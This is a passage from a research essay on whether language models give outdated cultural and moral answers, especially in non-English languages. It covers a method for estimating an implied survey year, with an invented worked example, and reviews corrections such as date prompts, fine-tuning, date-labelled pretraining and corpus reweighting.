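The question about homosexuality in Hong Kong is the most useful of the four because both predicted errors are large and in opposite directions.

These figures also show that a better match in the local language can still come from old text. Suppose a model answers 0.74 about homosexuality when asked in English and 0.29 when asked in Chinese. The Chinese answer is closer to current opinion in Hong Kong, 0.15 away instead of 0.30, but it is about twenty years out of date. The gains in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* could therefore come from current or outdated text.

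Several other results fit the influence of English better than the influence of old text. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports that models gave fairly neutral answers on most subjects but progressive ones on matters such as social tolerance, whichever company had built them. Old text should have made them less progressive there. However, the same models leaned toward Dutch, German and Japanese values. A shared set of values from post-training would explain the similarity between the models at least as well as English influence does.

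Post-training is also the most likely reason gpt-4o-mini condemned tax cheating and fare dodging almost everywhere. Its answers were stricter than public opinion in nearly every country, including the English-speaking ones, so borrowing those countries' present values wouldn't produce that strictness. Old text would explain it only if nearly every population had once been much stricter about taxes and fares, which seems unlikely.

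The low Arabic scores for acceptance of homosexuality in the forum test are the most likely to reflect old text, since English influence would have raised them. But the model may also have learned current Arabic opinion correctly. The high Chinese scores are harder to attribute to older Chinese writing. Without surveys from several years, neither result can definitively show whether the model's answers reflect older attitudes.

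### Estimating an implied year for each language

Researchers could estimate an implied year for a language with existing surveys and models. The closest-year method described earlier needs several changes, because it can't produce an answer newer than the latest survey and it turns random errors into apparent lags. A workable design would be:

1. Choose countries where interviewers used one language in every survey wave, and questions that appeared in at least three waves.
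2. Take the questions from the official questionnaire in that language.
3. Ask the model what percentage of adults in the country would choose each answer, without naming a year. Ask in the local language and in English, and vary the wording and the order of the answers.
4. Draw a line through the survey results for each question, and continue it past the newest wave.
5. Find the year at which the lines come closest to the model's answers on all the questions together.
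6. Repeat the calculation after shuffling the model's errors between questions, and work out an error range.

The English questions are a control. If a model's answers about Thailand lag by the same amount in English and Thai, Thai text isn't needed to explain the lag. The control works only if both versions ask the same thing, and official translations sometimes differ. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* notes that the Vietnamese version of the statement about working mothers describes a mother who "spends too much time working", rather than one who works for pay. People in Vietnam answered the Vietnamese version, so the English control should be a fresh translation of that version, not the original English.

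#### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Interviewers surveyed the speakers of a language in 2006, 2012 and 2018, and opinion moved steadily. The figures are percentages of people who agree:

| Statement | 2006 | 2012 | 2018 | Change per year | English speakers now | Model, local language | Model, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce is acceptable | 30 | 42 | 54 | +2 | 74 | 44 | 57 |
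| Children suffer when their mother works | 60 | 54 | 48 | −1 | 28 | 53 | 47 |
| Obedience is important in a child | 40 | 46 | 52 | +1 | 22 | 55 | 51 |
| Religion is very important | 74 | 62 | 50 | −2 | 30 | 59 | 48 |

Taken alone, the divorce answer in the local language is ten points below the 2018 result. Opinion rose by two points a year, so the answer matches 2013. The obedience answer is three points above the 2018 result and matches 2021. To combine the questions, let m be the model's answer to a question, h the latest survey result and b the change per year. The lag that fits all the answers best, in the sense of the smallest total squared error, is

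L = −Σ b(m − h) / Σ b².

Questions on which opinion moved faster get more weight, because a given error on them corresponds to fewer years. In the local language, the terms b(m − h) are −20, −5, +3 and −18, which sum to −40. The squares of b sum to 10, so the lag is 4 years and the implied year is 2014. The closest-year method would have picked 2012, because the 2012 survey is nearest to the four answers.

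For the English prompts, the terms are 6, 1, −1 and 4, so the lag is −1 year and the implied year is 2019. The same model's answers are five years older in the local language than in English.

The formula works only when opinion changes at a constant rate. If opinion changes direction between survey waves, a program has to try each year in turn. Extending the trend past the newest survey is a guess, since the trend may have slowed or reversed.

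#### Checking for chance and English influence

If the model's errors had nothing to do with how opinion moved, it shouldn't matter which error goes with which statement. The four local-language errors (−10, +5, +3 and +9 points) can be matched to the four statements in 24 ways. The average lag over all 24 is zero, and only the real arrangement gives a lag as large as 4 years, which is mild evidence of a real lag. With dozens of statements, there would be too many arrangements to try them all, so a program would take a random sample.

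An error range can come from how badly the answers fit a single lag. If the model were exactly four years behind on every question, its errors would be −8, +4, −4 and +8 points. The real errors differ from these by r = −2, 1, 7 and 1. With n questions, the standard error of the lag is

√(Σ r² / ((n − 1) Σ b²)) = √(55 / 30) = 1.35 years.

With only four questions, the 95% range is about 4.3 years on either side, so the true lag could be more than eight years or none at all. The range for the five-year difference between the languages is wider, at 5.6 years on either side. Forty questions that behaved like these four would narrow the range for the lag to about 0.8 years on either side. In practice the range would be wider than that, because attitudes to divorce and religion tend to change together, so questions about them aren't fully independent evidence.

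The model's four answers in the local language are all further from English speakers' views than the 2018 results are, so English influence can't explain them. Its four answers in English are all slightly closer to those views than the 2018 results are, so the implied year of 2019 may reflect a pull toward English speakers rather than knowledge of what happened after 2018.

A pull of this kind can hide a lag. If old text alone would lead to an answer of 46% on divorce, the lag would be four years. If the model also moved a fifth of the way toward English speakers, it would answer 46 + 0.2 × (74 − 46) = 51.6%, and the lag would seem to be only 1.2 years. Researchers could estimate both influences together by fitting

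m = (1 − s) × h(T − L) + s × e,

where T is the year of the latest survey, h(T − L) is local opinion L years earlier, e is English speakers' current opinion and s is the strength of the pull. This needs questions on which the past and English speakers' views lie in different directions. If every question were like the one about obedience in Pakistan, many combinations of L and s would fit almost equally well.

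#### Newer surveys

Another weakness of the World Values Survey as a standard for models is that they have probably seen its questions and published results, as Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) point out in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. Much of the writing about these results is in English, so a model might reproduce the latest figures when asked in English but not when asked in Thai. Its Thai answers could then seem outdated even if the Thai text in its corpus were up to date.

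They used the European Social Survey instead, which has run since 2002 and completed its eleventh round in 2023–24. For European languages, its more frequent rounds would let researchers estimate the trend better than the three or four waves the World Values Survey has for most countries. Its data also run several years later, so researchers would have to extend the trend less far.

Wightman and colleagues compared how closely ten models agreed with respondents of different generations, testing only in English. A model with outdated values might agree most with older people. On average, the models agreed least with the youngest and the oldest respondents, but the pattern differed so much between models that the average means little. The results show no general tendency, at least in English, for models to agree most with older people.

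### What the estimate can't separate

A lag in Thai answers may come from Thai text or from what the model has learned about Thailand in other languages. Naming the country gives a model a lot of information on its own. When Daryani and colleagues asked in English about "a population of adults", the answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units on the Inglehart–Welzel map from a given country's latest position. Naming the country reduced this distance to between 0.15 and 0.24. Leaving the country out of a Thai prompt would make the language matter more, but the model would have to infer which population the question is about.

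Spanish partly solves this problem because interviewers use it in several countries. If Spanish text caused a lag, answers about Argentina, Chile and Uruguay should all be out of date, each by an amount that depends on how opinion changed there. Countries with several languages allow the opposite comparison, between languages within one country. In Nigeria's latest World Values Survey, interviewers used English for 55% of the 1,237 interviews, Hausa for 28% (about 352), Yoruba for 14% (about 170) and Igbo for 3% (about 40). The Hausa group is large enough for a rough estimate. However, language in Nigeria is correlated with region and religion, so a difference between the groups wouldn't be due to language alone.

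An answer can also match past opinion in one country because it reflects current opinion in another. The 44% on divorce in the worked example might be current opinion in a neighboring country with the same language. Comparing the answers with opinion in many countries as well as many years would reveal some of these cases. But if opinion in two countries has changed in the same way a decade apart, one country's opinions from ten years ago will be nearly identical to the other's current opinions on every question.

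Researchers also can't tell from testing a finished assistant whether a lag comes from its corpus or from post-training. The model may have learned up-to-date Turkish norms from its corpus and then lost them in post-training because the example answers came from elsewhere, or post-training may have hidden old norms in English but not in Turkish. To find out, they would need to ask the base model and the assistant the same questions. Developers of open models sometimes release both. If the base model already showed the lag, post-training couldn't have caused it.

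### Does the lag grow with the age of the text?

A difference of five years between two languages would still not show that old text was the reason. The decisive test is whether languages with older text, or with more text in old-fashioned genres, have larger lags. With one estimate of the lag for each language, researchers could fit

lag = α + β × (average age of the text) + γ × (share of devotional text) + δ × log(amount of text).

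The value of β is 1 if each additional year of age adds a year to the lag, and 0 if age makes no difference. English influence implies no particular relationship between age and lag, but it should be stronger where a model has little text to learn from, so the equation must also include the amount of text.

Of the studies covered here, *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* comes closest to this test, but it examines the amount of text in each language rather than its age. The researchers asked GPT-4o 94 questions for each of 21 country-language pairs and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the country's average by at least half of that average. The error rate was more than five times higher in the languages with the least online text than in those with the most. A language's share of the world's websites, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 44% of the variation in error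 rates for GPT-4o and 72% for the older GPT-4-turbo.

This rule for counting errors probably exaggerates the differences. It counts a model's answer of 3 as wrong when people's average answer on a ten-point scale is 2, but counts an answer of 5 as right when the average is 8, although that answer is three times as far off. The rule therefore finds more "errors" on questions about whether something is justifiable when the population rejects it almost completely. Ethical norms were one of the three subjects on which models did clearly worse in languages with little text.

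The study doesn't show how old the answers are, because it used only the latest survey. It also can't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its genre, because some of its languages with the fewest websites, such as Hausa and Shona, may also have corpora with a large share of scripture. Swahili and Hindi had fewer errors than their small share of websites would suggest, and the researchers think this may be because many people in Kenya and India use English.

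The errors that Daryani and colleagues found don't track the amount of text as closely. Four of the five worst-placed countries were in East and Southeast Asia, rather than where text is scarcest. These errors concern current opinion rather than lag, but a test that only compared languages that have a lot of text with languages that have little would miss whatever causes them.

If a test of age took its countries from Daryani and colleagues' sample and excluded those where Vicario and colleagues list more than one interview language in the latest wave, it could use at most 18 languages besides English. Whether 18 is enough depends on how much the age of text differs between languages. If estimates of the lag are typically off by three years, and the age of a language's text typically differs from the average by one year, the standard error of β is about 3 / (1 × √18) = 0.7. Even a true value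 of 1 would then be hard to distinguish from 0. If the age of text typically differs from the average by three years, the standard error falls to about 0.24, which is small enough to distinguish 1 from 0.

None of those 18 languages is from sub-Saharan Africa, because interviewers used several languages in each of Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. The selection rule therefore excludes a region that has many of the languages whose corpora are largely scripture. Including Hausa and Amharic would require separate results for each interview language from both the latest and earlier waves.

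An experiment would avoid many of these problems. Researchers could further train two copies of one multilingual base model. The first copy would get Turkish pages from 2011–2015 and the second would get the same number from 2024, with identical text for both in every other language. The samples that Fedorova and colleagues sorted by crawl date already cover these periods in 41 languages. If the first copy gave older answers in Turkish but not in English, the difference would have to come from the Turkish text. Crawl dates are only a rough guide to age, so the researchers would also need to check when people wrote the pages and match the two samples by genre.

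## Corrections that have been tried and what they should aim at

Researchers have tried to correct outdated answers with methods ranging from changing the prompt, which takes the least work, to changing the corpus and retraining the model, which takes the most. Most tests that vary the date measure facts or task performance, and most tests of values compare a model with one recent survey. There is therefore little evidence that a correction moves a model's values from those of an older year to those of a newer one, and almost none for particular languages.

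### Naming the year

If a model knew how opinion in a country had changed, adding a year to the question should bring out the right answer. Saha and colleagues tested this by comparing each model's predictions with and without the year. They defined the benefit of naming a year as

b = W(P₀, G) − W(P₁, G),

where G is the survey result for that year, P₀ is the model's undated prediction, P₁ is its prediction when the prompt names the year, and W is the Wasserstein distance. A benefit of 0.05 means that the year brought the prediction 0.05 closer to the survey.

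Depending on the model, naming the year helped 20–44% of the predictions and hurt a similar share. In 11–54% of cases, the model gave exactly the same percentages with or without the year. The average benefit was close to zero or slightly negative.

The main exception was on questions where opinion had shifted by 0.20 or more. On these, naming the older year helped all six models on average, while naming the newer year still did little. This makes sense if a model's undated answers are already somewhat closer to recent opinion, which leaves more room for improvement on the older year. But it also means that naming a year helps a historian who wants the views of 1995 more than a user who wants to avoid them.

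Daryani and colleagues added the year of the latest survey to prompts that already named the country. The average improvement on the Inglehart–Welzel map ranged from −0.005 units for Claude to +0.009 for GPT, whose remaining error was about 0.18. A question without a date is usually about the present, so a large effect would have been surprising. Still, if the models' lags of 4.5 to 7 years were real, the date should have reduced the error. The researchers point out that a model may have learned more about past and present opinion than a date in the prompt can bring out.

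### Naming the country

Naming the country helps much more, removing roughly two thirds of the error in the same tests. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, asking GPT-4o to answer as a person from a given country improved the match for 71% of countries and territories. On a version of the map with a larger scale, Jordan's distance from the survey fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43 and Taiwan's from 2.40 to 3.94.

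The wording matters too. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to four models, covering 13 countries and seven languages. They compared three ways of mentioning the country. This table shows how much closer each brought the model's answers to the latest survey, compared with asking in English without naming a country:

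| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user is from the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answer as a person from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Predict how a person from the country would answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

The starting distances were between 0.31 and 0.37, so even GPT's best result closed only about a fifth of the gap. Some of the gap was unavoidable, because each model gave a single answer and no single answer can match a population that disagrees. Gemini's figures are less certain because it gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the prediction prompts.

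The improvements were largest on religion, gender roles and work, and smallest on trust in institutions and democracy. When a user mentions living in Jordan and then asks for advice, as in the first row, the country makes the least difference for every model. That may be appropriate, since mentioning a country isn't a request for its majority opinion.

None of these results shows that naming a country makes an answer more recent, because both studies compared the answers only with the latest available survey. If a model's information about Jordan dates from 2010, naming Jordan could bring its answers much closer to current opinion and still leave them years out of date.

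### Moving a model's facts to a chosen year

Dates are more useful for correcting facts than norms. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,148 questions from tables in the English Wikipedia, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Meta's LLaMA2 was pretrained on data up to September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019.

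They tried three corrections. One was a prompt that named the target year and included five example questions with that year's answers. Another was fine-tuning on 5,000 questions, again with the target year's answers but without naming any year. For this they chose questions that the model could already answer correctly in some of ten attempts, because they wanted to change which of its facts it used, not to teach it new ones. The last was fine-tuning on the most recent answer that the model already seemed to know for each question, even if that answer was older than the target year. These are the scores for the largest LLaMA2 model, where 100 would mean that every answer had exactly the right words:

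| Version of the model | Judged by 2021 answers | Judged by 2022 answers | Judged by the best-matching year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompted for 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned to 2021 | 29.2 | 20.8 | 56.7 |
| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 23.7 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuned to the newest answers it knew | 23.5 | 25.7 | 57.9 |

The scores in the last column count an answer as correct if it was right in any year since 2000. These scores changed by at most 2 points, so the corrections mostly replaced old facts with newer ones that the model had already learned. Fine-tuning toward an earlier year also worked. A model tuned to 2010 scored up to 2.8 times as high as the unchanged model on that year's answers.

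Two control experiments make this more convincing. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on answers from random years, its answers did not shift toward the present. Fine-tuning on Natural Questions, a general question set published in 2019, shifted them toward 2017. Developers who fine-tune on a standard dataset could therefore make a model's facts older without noticing.

Social norms may not respond in the same way. A question about divorce has a distribution of answers in a given year rather than one correct answer, as a question about who holds an office does, and "2022" appears next to officeholders in text far more often than next to attitudes. The method also works only if the model has already learned the newer answer. In a language whose corpus is mostly scripture, there may be no recent views on divorce for fine-tuning to bring out.

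Researchers could easily adapt the experiment to values by fine-tuning one copy of a model on survey results from the 1990s and another on the latest results for the same questions, then checking whether the two copies' answers to other questions diverged. Saha and colleagues suggest something similar, training models to predict how response distributions change between surveys.

### Training on survey answers

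Several teams have fine-tuned models on survey data to match the answers of particular groups or countries, rather than those of particular years. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) describes models that matched people's answers significantly better after being trained to predict a group's full distribution of responses.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models the age, religion and general outlook of real respondents from 12 countries in the latest World Values Survey, and had them predict each person's answer to a question. Ziaei trained on 100,000 answers to 15 questions and tested on six others. Besides accuracy, Ziaei measured how well the predictions preserved the variety of opinion, by dividing the standard deviation of the predicted answers by that of the real ones. A value of 1 means the predictions vary as much as the real answers,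 and 0 means the model predicts the same answer for everyone in a country.

| Stage of training | Answers predicted correctly | Variety of opinion | Distance from real distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 3.1 70B) | 50.3% | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| After training on example answers | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| After training on better and worse answers | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| After further training on the survey | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.55 |

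Training on the survey made the predictions more accurate but more uniform. For Nigeria the variety fell to 0.11, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 in the Western countries. The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because always guessing the most common answer to each question would be right 52.6% of the time. Of the models compared, the base model was closest to the real distributions. Survey training therefore mainly repaired damage from ordinary post-training, although the differences between 0.52 and 0.55 are well within the margin of error.

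Sampling the model's answers more randomly didn't restore the lost variety. Mixing in some answers from a model without this training raised variety from 0.51 to 0.62 on a separate set of answers, but variety for Nigeria still reached only 0.36.

Lost variety can also distort a model's implied year. In the original toy example, acceptance of a practice rises from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2020. Suppose the true figure is 40% and the model has learned it, but training has pushed its prediction toward the majority view, down to 25%. Its implied year moves from 2010 to 2002 or 2003. If the true figure were 60%, the same push would make its implied year too late. A correction that increases accuracy could therefore make a model seem more outdated on questions where a newer norm is still a minority view.

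Surveys also age, so a model that matches the latest World Values Survey results perfectly is already four to nine years behind.

### Dates in pretraining

Developers could instead give a model the date of each document during training. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) reviews earlier attempts, in which researchers trained a separate model on each period or trained one model to predict when a document was written. A simpler method is to put a label before the text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested this mainly with web addresses, but "Date: 2004" would work in the same way. The model receives the label as input but is trained to predict only the document that follows. If old and new documents express different views of marriage, the model can learn to associate each view with its date instead of blending them.

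Models trained only on labeled text did worse when a prompt had no label, so the researchers removed the labels for the last 10% of training. That makes the model usable without labels, but it may bring back some of the blending. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a related problem in artificial languages generated by grammar rules. Models trained with labels were worse than other models at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt, but just as good with a long one. Most questions to an assistant are short and undated, so a developer would probably need to add the current date label to every prompt automatically.

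The date labels also have to be right. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes models with separate cutoff years and warns that scanned documents with wrong dates can give a model information from after its cutoff. For outdated norms, dating a text too late is the more harmful mistake. If developers use the crawl date, a model learns from a page written in 2001 and crawled in 2024 that the views of 2001 are current.

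Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, trained separate small models, called experts, on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024. When a question has a date, their system ignores every expert whose text ends after that date and combines the predictions of the rest. This reduced errors that relied on future knowledge by up to 15%. However, the system excludes only later text, so for a question about today it uses all the experts, including the one trained on text from 2013 and 2014. To produce current norms, it would have to give the newest experts more weight. The tests covered only facts and standard language tasks.

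### Continued training on recent text

Training an existing model further on recent text costs much less than training a new one. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, tested this approach with GPT-2 on eight tasks, such as recognizing an American politician's party from a tweet. A five-year gap between the training and test data could lower the score on that task by 40 points out of 100, but only by about one point on rating restaurant reviews. Continued training on unlabeled text from the target year helped a little, but fine-tuning on labeled examples from that year helped far more.

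Longpre and colleagues found that scores fell by 2.8 points on average for each year between the fine-tuning examples and the test, and by 0.4 for each year between the pretraining text and the test. If values behaved like these tasks, each year of age in the post-training example answers would matter about seven times as much as a year of age in the corpus. The smaller effect still accumulates, because a corpus can be decades old and example answers rarely are.

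Recent text at the end of pretraining may also update some of a model's habits but not others. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used verb tense to find the year a model treats as the present. In the open model OLMo2, that year shifted between stages of pretraining as the mix of data changed. The smallest version's verb tenses put the present in 2023, its cutoff year, but the Wikipedia articles it predicted best were from October 2018. A model could probably write as though it were 2024 and still give the moral opinions of an earlier decade.

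### When there is little recent text

The most direct correction is to remove old text, or old-fashioned genres, from the corpus. Large languages would still have plenty of text. Common Corpus would have about 71 billion tokens of French without its historical books and newspapers, almost six times as much as all its Polish text. But the collection used to improve Llama's Yiddish would shrink from 915 million words to fewer than 200 million without its digitized books.

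Removing a source of training text lowers a model's scores even in English. Longpre and colleagues trained models on the Pile with one source left out at a time and tested them on questions from many fields. Leaving out books, only 7% of the text, lowered the average score by 2.7%. Leaving out the Common Crawl pages, 27% of the text, lowered it by 4.8%. The model without books also produced less toxic text, so the developer has to choose between ability and politeness. But removing the 9% of a web corpus that a program rated lowest in quality raised the average by 2.5%. Such filters usually select text that resembles books and encyclopedias, though, so they may favor older or more formal writing.

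Reweighting keeps the old text but shows the model recent documents more often. Suppose that 80% of a corpus comes from 2000 and 20% from 2020, with opinion as in the toy example:

| Treatment of the corpus | Old share of what the model reads | Model's answer | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every document once | 80% | 28% | 2004 |
| Recent documents 4 times | 50% | 40% | 2010 |
| Recent documents 16 times | 20% | 52% | 2016 |
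| Old documents removed | 0% | 60% | 2020 |

The Pile's repeated copy of Wikipedia gave models a later effective cutoff, which is some evidence that repetition has this effect. But a model trained on the same documents 16 times may memorize them instead of learning how people write, and the recent documents may not discuss the subject.

Developers can reweight by genre in the same way, for instance by training a model on more forum posts and fewer sermons. This can be done even in languages where few documents have reliable dates, but it requires a genre classifier, and existing classifiers don't cover most of the languages whose corpora are largely scripture.

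For those languages, the remaining option is to pay people to write new text. This might take less text than expected, because a small amount can have a large effect on the subjects it covers. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 passages about divorce, 600 of them old. The toy model's answer is 36%. Adding 2,000 recent passages would reduce the old share to 20% and raise the answer to 52%. At 300 words each, the new passages would total 600,000 words, or about six long novels.

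Nobody seems to have tested whether this works for norms. The writers would also have to be typical of the language's speakers. If most were young and lived in the capital, their passages could make the model's answers as unrepresentative as they were before.

### Whether recent raters already update a model's values

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* suggests that raters with present-day views may already bring a model up to date in post-training, in which case developers may not need a special correction. This is plausible because supervised fine-tuning changes a model's stances quickly, but using present-day raters doesn't guarantee an up-to-date model. Example answers stay in use long after people write them, and even Natural Questions, which was only a few years old at the time, shifted LLaMA2's factual answers toward 2017. When another language model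 does the rating, its preferences depend on its own training data.

OpenAI's successive models don't suggest steady updating either. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the world average between traditional and secular values, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, and GPT-4-turbo was more traditional. OpenAI released all five within four years, and no society moved back and forth like that in the same period. The researchers think human feedback may explain the secular shift in GPT-3.5-turbo, but OpenAI has published too little about the later models to explain their shifts.

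The larger gap in the argument concerns language. A rater in Ohio who prefers an up-to-date English answer gives the model no information about current norms among Hausa speakers. Training on that preference could leave the model's Hausa answers unchanged or push them toward American views, and they would still be wrong in both cases. Ziaei found that a difference in variety of opinion between Western and other countries appeared during ordinary post-training, before any training on the survey. This finding doesn't measure how dated the answers are, but it suggests that post-training affects some populations' answers more than others.

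Recent raters could update a model's norms in a language if enough of them rated answers in that language about family, religion and similar subjects. Researchers could test this by measuring the lag in one language before and after its speakers rate such answers, with a second language as a control.

### Should a model match current opinion?

All of these corrections need a target. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* explicitly assumes that models should reflect contemporary opinion. There is a good case for this. People who ask for advice have to live with their present neighbors and employers, and an answer based on the norms of 1995 can embarrass them. The older majority's views also have no special authority, because nobody chose them. They are in the model because a library scanned certain books or a website stayed online. Finally, developers can measure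 current opinion with surveys.

But current opinion can be unjust. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model trained on present-day preferences will learn today's moral blind spots, as a model trained before the abolition of slavery would have learned to defend slavery. If many people then take their views from such models, those blind spots could become permanent. The paper proposes that models should learn how values change instead of copying the values of one moment.

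To study this, they fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3 on text from each century from the 13th to the 21st and used the resulting 18 models as stand-ins for the people of each period. A separate assistant model then had to keep up with the stand-ins' changing preferences (a task called PG-Follow) or anticipate them (PG-Predict). In a third task, PG-Coevolve, the stand-ins also learned from the assistant, to imitate the feedback loop between people and models.

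The researchers compared two strategies. One retrains the assistant on each century's preferences as they arrive. The other continues the recent trend and trains the assistant on the preferences it predicts. They combined each strategy with two common training methods. One, RLHF, first trains a separate model to imitate the raters, while the other, DPO, learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the best score for each combination, using whichever of two ways of extrapolating did better in that case:

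| Task and training method | Retraining each century | Continuing the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up, RLHF | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Keeping up, DPO | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Anticipating, RLHF | 23.3 | 29.5 |
| Anticipating, DPO | 31.7 | 31.3 |

With DPO, which gave the higher scores, forecasting did no better than keeping up, even at anticipating later values. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and acknowledge that their historical models reflected past values only weakly. That isn't surprising, since Llama 3 had learned from modern text first. More than 99% of the documents were in English, so the experiment doesn't show how moral change differs between languages.

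The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as progress. Qiu and colleagues say they assume no direction for it, but their scoring for anticipation rewards an assistant for being close to the values of later centuries, which makes later values better by definition. That may be a tolerable approximation over 800 years, but it is not over 20, because opinion often reverses. If acceptance of a practice rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2010 and then fell to 40% in 2020, continuing the trend from 2010 would predict 100% for 2020, an error of 60 points. Keeping the 2010 figure would give an error of 20 points.

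Reversals are also awkward for anyone who wants models to match current opinion. Self-reported bias has risen in recent American data, and people in Bangladesh have become less opposed to army rule. Few developers would want an update that made a model more prejudiced or more favorable to military government. Someone who welcomes only the updates that make a model more tolerant is following a moral view rather than current opinion, and is using surveys when they agree with that view. This may be reasonable, but the moral view then has to be defended on other grounds.

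Another problem is that a population rarely has one opinion. In the 2018 survey in Bangladesh, 39% called army rule good and 61% bad. Speakers of one language can also live in countries with very different norms. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* suggests the average of all countries' opinions as an ideal, since no model can agree with every country. But Australia scores 0.74 and Pakistan 0.15 on whether divorce is justifiable, and their average of about 0.45 describes neither country.

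Many of these objections are weaker when a model describes opinion instead of expressing its own. A model can report that 39% of people in Bangladesh called army rule good without recommending it. Such reports should give the full distribution from the newest reliable survey, with its date and ideally the earlier figures. Daryani and colleagues argue that giving a society the same values for 1999 and 2023 can make a passing opinion look like a permanent trait of its people. Stating the trend avoids this and leaves the moral question to the reader.

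However, results for describing opinions don't transfer to giving advice. The models Wedgwood and colleagues tested often gave one answer when predicting a person's opinion and another when answering someone from the same country. The researchers take no position on how far a model should adapt to a user's country. If a user asks whether a mother should go back to work, a developer might reasonably want the model to explain the considerations and mention what people nearby are likely to think, without adopting the majority's answer.

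Some requests cannot be answered with a neutral description. A model that writes a wedding invitation in Korean has to choose a level of politeness, and one that writes a story about a family has to decide who cooks dinner. Present-day usage seems the right target for wording, because an archaic form of address has little moral value and can confuse the reader. Matching present-day family roles would mean copying an unequal division of housework wherever it is still common, but avoiding that division in every story would misrepresent the lives of many readers. The developer therefore has to decide how often stories should show it.
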